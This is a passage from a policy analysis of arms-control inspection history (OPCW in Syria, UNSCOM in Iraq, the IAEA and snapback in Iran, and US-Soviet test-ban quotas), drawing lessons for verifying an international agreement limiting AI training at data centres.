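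Fear of retaliation may also deter governments from requesting inspections. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a joint request to spread the risk, and expects the Council to reject a retaliatory request from Syria as frivolous. That expectation overlooks the voting rule, which makes even frivolous requests hard to block. If Syria had asked to inspect an American site, 31 members would have had to vote against the request to stop it, and every abstention would have helped Syria.

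An inspection could also go wrong. The inspectors might find nothing, letting the suspected state claim that they had cleared it, or the state might refuse to let them in, showing everyone that the OPCW's strongest power had failed. Trapp thinks governments worried about damaging the procedure, which gives each of them a reason to save it for a safer occasion. Tucker warned that waiting makes the first request more of a political event every year. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged governments to set a precedent for using the procedure.

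That first request would raise an unsettled legal question about whether a state must consult before it can demand an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must exhaust all consultations first. A single round of clarification through the Council can take 12 days, and the requesting state might then have to ask for another. The European Union replies that consultation is optional, and the drafting history supports this view. An early text said that states "shall" try to clarify the matter first, and negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible".

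The Council was also used to consensus, having made nearly all its decisions that way for about 15 years even though the treaty allowed it to vote. Trapp describes how this delayed decisions and weakened some provisions, but it also helped the OPCW obtain missing declarations and keep Russia and the United States cooperating after both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles. Governments that had solved most problems quietly were reluctant to start accusing one another.

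Syria provides the best evidence that the voting rule was not the obstacle. In September 2013, the Council instructed the OPCW to inspect any Syrian site that any party named, unless the Director-General considered the inspection unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection. According to Trapp, nobody ever used this procedure either.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

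On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention. The OPCW and the United Nations removed or destroyed the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes in roughly a year, during a civil war, so Assad could no longer use those chemicals even if he had kept others.

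Syria had declared 26 sites, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By 2014 inspectors doubted that the list was complete, and there were reports of chlorine attacks. The Director-General set up one team to examine the declaration and another, the Fact-Finding Mission, to establish whether attacks had taken place. Both operated with Syria's consent. Trapp considers this a sensible adaptation when governments would not use the formal procedures, but the parties had not negotiated terms of reference for the teams. The teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and both governments could challenge their methods afterwards.

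Consultations on the declaration had no deadline. The OPCW would point to an inconsistency, Syria would explain it or amend the declaration, and the inspectors would return with more questions. The two sides had held 24 rounds by February 2021. Syria then refused a visa to the team's lead expert and offered to receive the team without that person, but the OPCW insisted on choosing its own staff. The dispute prevented the next full round for more than two years, even though Syria had not formally refused to cooperate. Of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised by late 2024, 19 were still open.

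Syria also delayed inspections that the Council had ordered. In November 2016, the Council decided that inspectors should visit the Barzah research centre near Damascus twice a year. Greengarden recounts that the OPCW gave notice on 19 January 2017 of a visit on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns. It admitted the inspectors on 25 February, but they did not see every area. A later visit, in November 2017, found no listed chemicals and nothing that broke the rules.

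Security was a real problem in Syria. Inspectors investigating an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 met a hostile crowd and explosives, and could not enter the town until almost a week after reaching the country. But a government can also cite security to gain time to empty a laboratory, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the danger is real. The United States, France and Britain fired 76 missiles at Barzah that April, although an inspection five months earlier had found no violations there. They had not tried a challenge inspection, under which inspectors could have demanded entry within five days of the notice.

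### Investigations that expired

The Fact-Finding Mission could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but could not name the culprit. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. Its members came from the UN and the OPCW. The Century Foundation notes that in 2016 the Mechanism held Syrian government forces responsible for at least three chlorine attacks, which Assad's government denied.

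The investigation could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal. Two days later, the investigators reported that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, which then expired.

Russia criticised the investigators for failing to visit Khan Shaykhun, among other things. It supported a rival draft resolution that would have extended the investigators' mandate but made them reconsider their finding, which also failed to pass. The criticism had some substance, since a site visit might have strengthened the evidence. But the vetoes left nobody to carry out a better investigation.

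An expiry date lets governments close a body that has become useless or biased. In the Security Council, it also lets any one of the five permanent members close a body it finds inconvenient. A veto normally preserves the existing situation, but vetoing the renewal of an expiring mandate ends the investigation. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France to close the investigation.

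The UN's expert panel on North Korea ended the same way. The Security Council created it in 2009 to monitor sanctions, and it had recently been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Russia vetoed its renewal on 28 March 2024, after failing to get an expiry date added to the sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions remained in force because they did not need renewal. In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which published its first report in May 2025. Russia cannot close this team, but it can dismiss the team's findings more easily than the panel's, because the team has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and its allies and close partners.

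### The 2018 vote and Syria's suspension

Supporters of investigating the Syrian attacks, unlike supporters of the North Korea panel, could move the work to an organisation where Russia had no veto. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain called for the OPCW to take over naming perpetrators. The measure needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and in June it passed with 82 votes, or 77 per cent. The OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team within its permanent staff, so the team did not need the Security Council to renew it.

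Opponents of the new unit then tried to change the 2019 budget, which included money for it. Iran proposed several amendments, but the parties defeated them all and passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. According to Al-Bab (2019), the OPCW had decided almost everything by consensus for two decades before a small group of countries, led by Russia, repeatedly tried to obstruct its work on Syria.

The opponents also argued that naming perpetrators amounted to amending the convention, which requires a different procedure, and intruded on the Security Council's powers. Their worry about turning inspectors into a court was reasonable, because the convention gives its political bodies the central role in judging compliance. The decision limits the team to gathering information that helps identify those responsible, and leaves any action against them to the member states.

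In April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved, and Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021, the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the OPCW. The suspension came four years after the attacks and removed only one vote among 193. It did not get inspectors into any sites, and the visa dispute continued.

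### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to help the OPCW find whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme. The organisation suspects that the programme involved about 100 sites besides the 26 that Syria declared in 2013. In May 2026, inspectors reached several high-priority undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets.

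The Syrian mission to the OPCW gave more exact figures, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Searchers had found 54 aerial bombs like those Assad's forces used at Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013. They had also found sarin ingredients and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. The authorities had arrested 18 people connected with the programme, including senior officers. The Ltamenah bombs are especially significant because they fit a conclusion the identification team had reached six years earlier without access to Syria.

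*UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited years of work by OPCW officials and the new government's cooperation. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

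The discoveries settle the dispute over Syria's declaration, which was incomplete. They are weaker evidence that a challenge inspection would have exposed the omissions. Inspectors now have witnesses, the government's help, more than 100,000 pages of documents and access to places that were previously closed to them, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In 2014, a government requesting an inspection would have had to know which building to name, and Assad's officials could have used the five days to move the bombs. Even with the help inspectors now have, the search is slow, and in early November 2026, almost two years after Assad fell, an OPCW team was still finding equipment that had probably been part of the programme.

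## Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran

Unlike the inspectors in Syria, those in Iraq did not depend on the government's consent, at least formally. In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and the Council created a new inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest. In Resolution 707 that August, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see.

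The UN Security Council was to keep its embargo on Iraqi oil until it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Delay therefore cost Iraq money, which should have encouraged it to cooperate. But the United States could veto a decision to lift the embargo, and in March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that disarmament alone would be enough to end it. After that, Iraq had less to gain from letting the inspectors finish.

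### The standoff at the Ministry of Agriculture

On 5 July 1992, an UNSCOM team arrived at the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad, where it expected to find archives on banned weapons. Iraqi officials refused to let it in, arguing that a search would violate Iraq's sovereignty. The inspectors stayed in their cars and watched the exits so that nobody could carry the archives away unseen. Hostile crowds gathered, and after a man tried to stab one of the inspectors, the team ended its 17-day watch and left on 22 July.

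The United States and its allies threatened to use force, and Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat in charge of UNSCOM, agreed with Iraq that a new team would come but that only inspectors from countries that had stayed out of the war against Iraq would search the building. They went in on 28 July, 23 days after the first request, and found no archive. They could not tell whether there had ever been one, because nobody had watched the exits for six days, which was enough time to remove it.

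A state can reasonably object to inspectors from a country it was recently at war with. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly excludes nationals of the state that requests a challenge inspection, but everyone knows this rule in advance, so it causes no delay. Iraq raised its objection at the gate and gained a three-week delay as well as the inspection team it wanted.

### Sensitive sites and presidential palaces

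In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden them, which led its inspectors to the barracks and offices of the units that protected President Saddam Hussein. In March 1996, Iraqi guards held up its teams at several of these sites for as long as 17 hours. In June they refused entry altogether.

Ekéus then agreed to a separate procedure for sites that Iraq called "sensitive". The team would wait at the gate for a senior Iraqi official, and four inspectors would go in first. Iraq promised not to move anything in the meantime. Ekéus had some reason to accept, since even a few inspectors could learn more inside a site than a full team kept outside. However, Iraq could decide which sites were sensitive, even after the team had arrived, and four people were too few to search a large military base quickly.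 Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, obtained larger teams for large sites in December 1997, but by then Iraq was refusing all access to a second category, the presidential sites.

The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq over access to its presidential palaces. On 23 February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan averted the attack by signing an agreement in Baghdad. Iraq again promised unrestricted access and accepted inspections of eight presidential sites under special rules. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, and a commissioner appointed by Annan would head the group. UN surveyors had found that the eight sites covered about 31.5 square kilometres and contained more than 1,000 buildings.

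The first visits began on 26 March, a month after the agreement. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, reported that Iraq had cleared out all the sites and that those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. The visits were almost useless for finding evidence, but they gave UNSCOM a first look at the buildings and established that no place in Iraq was completely closed.

On 5 August 1998, Iraq stopped inspections of new sites while allowing UNSCOM to keep monitoring known ones, and on 31 October it stopped the monitoring too. It reversed both decisions two weeks later, when American bombers were already on their way. In December, guards turned an inspection team away from an office of the ruling Baath party. Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The next day, he withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.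 UNSCOM's inspectors never returned, and its successor entered Iraq only after Resolution 1441 of November 2002 put the palaces back under the same rules as every other site.

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had hidden a biological programme in the early years of inspections. In many of the later standoffs, which looked much the same to outsiders, it seems to have been protecting the president's security and its own pride rather than a stockpile.

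### American intelligence and the inspectorate

Iraq had long accused the American inspectors of spying. In October 1997 it ordered them out, and it expelled them on 13 November. Butler withdrew nearly everyone else rather than let Iraq choose his staff, and the inspectors returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. In January 1998, Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US marine, saying the team had too many Americans and Britons.

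The accusation was partly true. Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post in March 1999 that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM as cover for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM had cameras at weapons sites that sent pictures to Baghdad over a radio network. The Americans had hidden equipment in this network to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's leaders knowing.

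From 1996, UNSCOM inspectors used radio scanners to catch Iraqi guards ordering one another to move material before a search. This helped answer the Security Council's questions about disarmament, whereas separate, hidden equipment collected military intelligence that had little to do with disarmament. Such intelligence could get the people being watched killed. The bombing of December 1998 hit units that guarded Saddam Hussein, though it is unclear how much the hidden equipment's intercepts helped to choose the targets.

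Even so, sending the Americans home would not have solved the problem, because the equipment would have stayed in the radio network. The 1992 standoff also came several years before the operation. A joint inspection of the network by Iraqi and UN engineers would have been a better answer. Part of the problem was that UNSCOM depended on governments, which lent it inspectors and usually paid their salaries. Its successor, which the Council created in 1999, employed its own staff. Spying is still possible under that arrangement, but inspectors have less reason to report to an intelligence service when their promotions depend on the UN.

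### What this means for military data centres

Governments that negotiate limits on AI will probably want to exempt their military data centres. They have a strong case, since a device that monitors a centre's network for forbidden training could also copy its traffic. Inspections have been used for spying before, when the United States gathered intelligence on Iraq's military through UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body.

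But a general exemption for military sites would make cheating easy. A state could station a few soldiers at a commercial data centre and declare it a military base. If it could claim the exemption after inspectors had arrived, as Iraq did with its sensitive sites, it would not have to plan ahead. The parties would at least have to fix the list of exempt sites and their boundaries before the agreement took effect.

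They could also limit the computing capacity of each exempt site. Exempting a site with 100 H100s would risk little, because the site would need most of a year to complete a training run that MIRI's draft forbids. But a state could link ten such sites with fast cables, so the limit would have to cover their combined capacity. For anything above the limit, managed access or the less intrusive checks in MIRI's draft would be safer than an exemption, because inspectors would still learn whether the state was complying.

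### Iran's 24-day access deadline

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to prevent the open-ended bargaining that had weakened inspections in Iraq. Iran agreed to limit how it enriched uranium, which can be used in power stations or, when highly enriched, in bombs. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union lifted sanctions. A Joint Commission of these seven and Iran oversaw the deal, and the IAEA carried out the inspections.

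The Iran nuclear deal included a procedure for undeclared sites where the IAEA suspected nuclear work. INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out that only the IAEA could start this procedure, so a government with a suspicion had to persuade the agency first. According to *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, the IAEA would explain its concern and ask Iran to clarify. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, which would start a time limit.

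- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the question.
- If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do.
- Iran then had three days to do it.

If the IAEA requested access on 1 March, it would therefore have it by 25 March. The Joint Commission could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran, Russia and China had three votes, so the three European states, the EU and the United States could override them if they voted together. A further refusal would put Iran in breach of the deal and expose it to sanctions.

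The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, contrasted this procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that some had expected. Iran could use the 24 days to clean up a building, and the clarification period before the request had no time limit. Still, the procedure was a large improvement over what had happened at Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected Iran had tested bomb components. The agency asked to visit a building there in early 2012 but got samples only in September 2015, when Iranian technicians took the swabs. It reported that Iran's construction work since the request had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

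The harm from a 24-day delay depended on the type of evidence. Uranium dust is very hard to remove. In February 2019, IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran that Israel had publicly identified five months earlier, and found uranium particles even though Iran had emptied it. Computer files on weapon design leave no such traces. For an AI agreement, 24 days would be far too long, because in that time 10,000 H100s could do about eight times the training that MIRI's draft allows.

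No one ever tested the 24-day deadline. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two other places where it suspected past nuclear work. It made the request under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary inspection agreement that Iran was then applying, so the 24-day period never began. Iran refused access until late August. A vote in the Joint Commission might not have helped by then, because the United States had left the deal. The Europeans had four votes and would have needed Russia or China to reach the required five.

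### Snapback

The deal had a separate procedure for serious breaches. Its last stage was snapback, in which earlier UN sanctions would return automatically unless a decision was taken to keep them lifted.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission |
| 15 | If the Commission has not settled the matter, it can go to foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both |
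| 30 | Their time runs out, and the Commission considers any opinion from the board |
| 35 | The complaining state may notify the Security Council |
| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, the Council's president must do so |
| 65 | The old sanctions return unless the Council has adopted such a resolution |

The participants could extend the first 35 days by agreement, but the accused state could not do so alone. The advisory board's opinion was not binding. The UN Security Council (2015) set the 30-day period for its own stage in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal.

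The Council normally has to adopt a resolution to impose sanctions, and Russia or China can veto it. Under Resolution 2231, the Council would instead vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, which needed nine of 15 votes and no veto. France could therefore have restored the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and a Russian veto would have had the same effect. The online law forum Just Security calls this a "veto-proof path" to restoring sanctions. Germany could also start the procedure, but it has no veto, so restoring the sanctions would have required either a permanent member's veto or fewer than nine votes for keeping them lifted.

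The default outcome thus worked against Russia, whereas the expiry of the investigators' mandate in Syria had worked in its favour.

The mechanism had its own weaknesses. It restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once, a heavy penalty for a late answer about one building. Iran had said in the text of the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. Iran also had no comparable penalty that it could impose by default if the United States broke its promises. It could only complain and then reduce its own compliance.

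In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment the following year.

In August 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant and gave it a fixed right that leaving the deal could not remove. Just Security (2020) published a legal memorandum arguing, in reply, that a state that had ended its participation could not use a participant's right. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the American notification, and the Council's presidents took no action on it. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost everyone ignored this. Even an automatic procedure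 therefore depends on enough governments agreeing that it was validly started.

### Iran removes cameras and inspectors

Iran reduced the IAEA's access in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised it, Iran removed 27 surveillance cameras. Each step lengthened the gap in the agency's records, and reinstalling the cameras later could not fill it.

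In September 2023, Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said this removed about a third of the core group of his most experienced inspectors for Iran. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state reject individual inspectors, partly to keep out suspected spies, and Iran acted within that right. But inspectors who know how a plant normally looks and sounds are the most likely to notice a change, and the IAEA could not replace their experience by hiring others. The agreement allows the Director General to refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections, but that process is slow.

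### The return of sanctions in 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the inspectors left. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August. Their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October.

The procedure worked almost exactly as designed. On 8 September, South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft resolution to keep sanctions lifted, according to Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council. On 19 September the draft received four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China then proposed a delay of about six months, which the Council rejected on 26 September (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension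 of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The old sanctions returned the next day, and Russia and China could not veto them.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had not followed the dispute procedure properly, and that Resolution 2231 had expired in full on 18 October. The Europeans replied that only the parts suspending sanctions had lapsed. In December, the dispute also covered the committee that supervises the sanctions and the panel of experts that investigates breaches, according to Security Council Report (2025). The Europeans considered both restored, but Russia and China held that neither had any legal basis.

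Security Council sanctions committees include every Council member and decide by consensus, so Russia and China can hold up the appointment of a chair or experts. The snapback mechanism prevented a veto from blocking the return of the resolutions on Iran, but it did not protect the appointment of people to check compliance with them. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board, where nobody has a veto, partly filled this gap by asking Director General Rafael Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions, though he could report little without access.

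### The access dispute since June 2025

The IAEA itself was the first to interrupt inspections. According to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for safety reasons. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September on how to resume inspections. Grossi said it covered every facility in Iran. According to AFP's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'* (2025), Araghchi said it "does not create access" and expected further negotiations over access. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted that the deal had no timeline. Each side could therefore claim to be carrying it out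 while inspectors stayed away from the bombed sites.

According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. The Board then passed a resolution urging Iran to comply fully, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) attributes the cancellation to the resolution. Pressure from the Board thus deprived the inspectors of a procedure they might have used, though Iran had not yet let them use it at the most important sites.

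On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, and the IAEA stopped all its inspections there. A ceasefire began on 8 April. In June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum, reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), commits Iran to diluting its enriched uranium "under the supervision of the IAEA", by a method and schedule still to be agreed. Iran is to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme until there is a final deal. The negotiators gave themselves 60 days, which they could extend by agreement, to reach one.

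The memorandum does not give a date for inspections or name any site. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, reported criticism that the memorandum excused Iran's treaty violations until the final deal. The text does not suspend Iran's existing duty to admit inspectors, but the phrase "status quo" suited Iran's government, which was admitting hardly any.

Within days, the United States and Iran disagreed about inspections under the memorandum. US Vice President JD Vance announced on 22 June that Iran would let inspectors return and called it "a major milestone". The next day, Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for inspections of the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). Grossi read the memorandum as Vance did. "In order to supervise, we need to inspect," he said, as Tastan Sevinc (2026)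 reported. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that the final agreement would settle the matter, but the ceasefire had broken down by the end of the month, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

Since the war of February 2026, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's reports give enough detail to count them by condition.

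| Declared facilities | Number | Inspected from March to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant, counted as three units | 3 | Yes |
| Others unaffected by the strikes of June 2025 | 10 | No |
| Hit in June 2025, with nuclear material inside | 7 | No |
| Khondab reactor, hit while under construction | 1 | No |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, attacked according to Iran | 1 | No, and never before |

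### War damage and deliberate delay

Some of this delay is due to the war. Nobody should expect inspectors to work under bombardment, and in 2026 Israeli and American forces struck sites they had already hit. A bombed enrichment plant may also contain unexploded munitions, unstable tunnels and toxic uranium gas. The IAEA calls the situation unprecedented, and a delay of a few months to clear a safe route would be easy to justify.

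Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, went further in August 2026, saying that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Such a protocol would be useful, but Iran had already cancelled the Cairo agreement, which was written for this purpose.

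It is harder to blame bomb damage for the lack of access to the ten undamaged facilities, although the renewed war did make travel to some of them dangerous. Iran has also withheld information that requires no site visit. It has given the IAEA no report on the condition of the damaged plants or the whereabouts of their uranium. In February 2026, ten days before the second war began, the IAEA offered to examine the design documents of the Isfahan enrichment plant at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not arrange it. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes its growing concern.

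By September, France, Germany, Britain and the United States had issued a joint statement citing the IAEA for the view that no current technical or safety reason kept inspectors out of the damaged sites (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The United States was not a neutral judge of safety, since it had bombed those sites and was threatening to do so again, but the European Union agreed with the assessment.

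Iran's better argument is about how inspection findings could be used. In November, Gharibabadi suggested that the IAEA's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whatever the IAEA's motive, a report that the uranium at Isfahan had survived would show an attacker where to aim next. Iran has also accused the agency of aiding the attacks. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that Grossi rejected this, and no evidence comparable to that on UNSCOM has emerged. But Iran's worry about confidentiality has some basis. The IAEA circulated its report of 13 November 2026 to member states in confidence, and Reuters and the Associated Press had both seen it the same day.

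The IAEA could meet that concern by publishing less detail, delaying reports on exact locations or showing them to fewer people. Inspectors could still weigh the uranium and check the seals. Iran has instead made demands that would not improve an inspection. In June it wanted a final agreement and sanctions relief first. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not continue under American threats (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 29 November, Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). A condemnation might be justified, but it would not make the tunnels safer or the findings more accurate.

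An objection to inspection is legitimate if it would lead to a better finding. The pauses during the fighting met this test, and a demand for safe routes and tighter confidentiality would too. Iran's refusal to supply reports or open undamaged sites until it gets a political settlement is obstruction, though its motive may well be understandable. After two wars, the uncertainty about the uranium gives Iran leverage, and an inspector's report would reduce that uncertainty.

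### The Board's own delay

The IAEA's Board also caused some of the delay. The agency's statute required the Board to report its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but the Board put this off at five meetings, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Members hoped that waiting would lead Iran to cooperate again. The Board had no deadline for reporting, even though no state on it had a veto.

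The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 23 of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, and only Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto Security Council resolutions, so new sanctions were unlikely. At the Council in late October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

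Grossi told the Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt in satellite images to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. But the images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and they could not show what the vehicles carried. Before the first attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if it enriched the material further. The IAEA normally aims to check such material about once a month, but by the start of December 2026 it had not seen any of Iran's for nearly 18 months.

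## Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly inspected each other, rather than relying on international inspectors as in Iraq and Iran. This is the usual arrangement between two states. Chennery and colleagues found that the parties did the work themselves in 58 of 61 bilateral compliance mechanisms. It is also the closest model for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

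### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Sensors abroad can detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground explosion shakes the earth much like a small earthquake. Seismologists often could not tell the two apart, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of ambiguous tremors.

The two sides first disagreed about who could order an inspection. In 1958, Western experts wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member, according to Richards and Zavales in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). In 1960 the United States proposed that each side choose which events on the other's territory to inspect, up to an annual quota, without a vote or veto. The two sides then disagreed about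 the size of the quota.

In the test ban talks, the United States first asked for 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviet Union suggested three in 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies" (TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*). In December 1962 it again offered two or three, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked to a Soviet deputy minister without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently understood him to mean two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

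The United States wanted enough inspections to make a secret test risky. By 1962, its data suggested that 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. If there were 15 and three were secret tests, inspectors who chose seven events at random would visit at least one test site about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent if they chose three. Intelligence could improve these odds. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Search for Nuclear Testing in Areas of Seismic Events* (1962) shows that American analysts were already searching reconnaissance photographs of the areas around 18 unidentified events. But inspectors could visit a test site and still find no evidence of a test.

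Moscow wanted to protect military secrets, and Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) gives the American description of a single inspection, which would open up to 500 square kilometres to a team that included about fourteen American and British technicians, who could fly low over the area and drill. Seven inspections would expose at most 3,500 square kilometres, less than 0.02 per cent of the Soviet Union, but the Americans would choose the locations.

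The American proposal included an early form of managed access. The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation if it explained why, and the other side could then cancel the inspection without using up its quota. This addressed much of the Soviet concern, but Moscow did not respond when the Americans presented it in March. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes Khrushchev's reply to the President, in which he had called inspections unnecessary and said he was offering two or three only for the sake of an agreement.

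The Soviets also questioned the science. In January 1963, the diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that Washington had halved its quota because the earlier number had no foundation (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). He had a point, because American instruments could detect much smaller Soviet tests than American experts thought. The experts took magnitude 4.75 to mean an explosion of about 20 kilotons, but at the main Soviet test site it turned out to mean about 2.5 kilotons.

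In April, the United States and Britain reportedly suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three he had offered, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty the three countries signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal and provided for no inspections.

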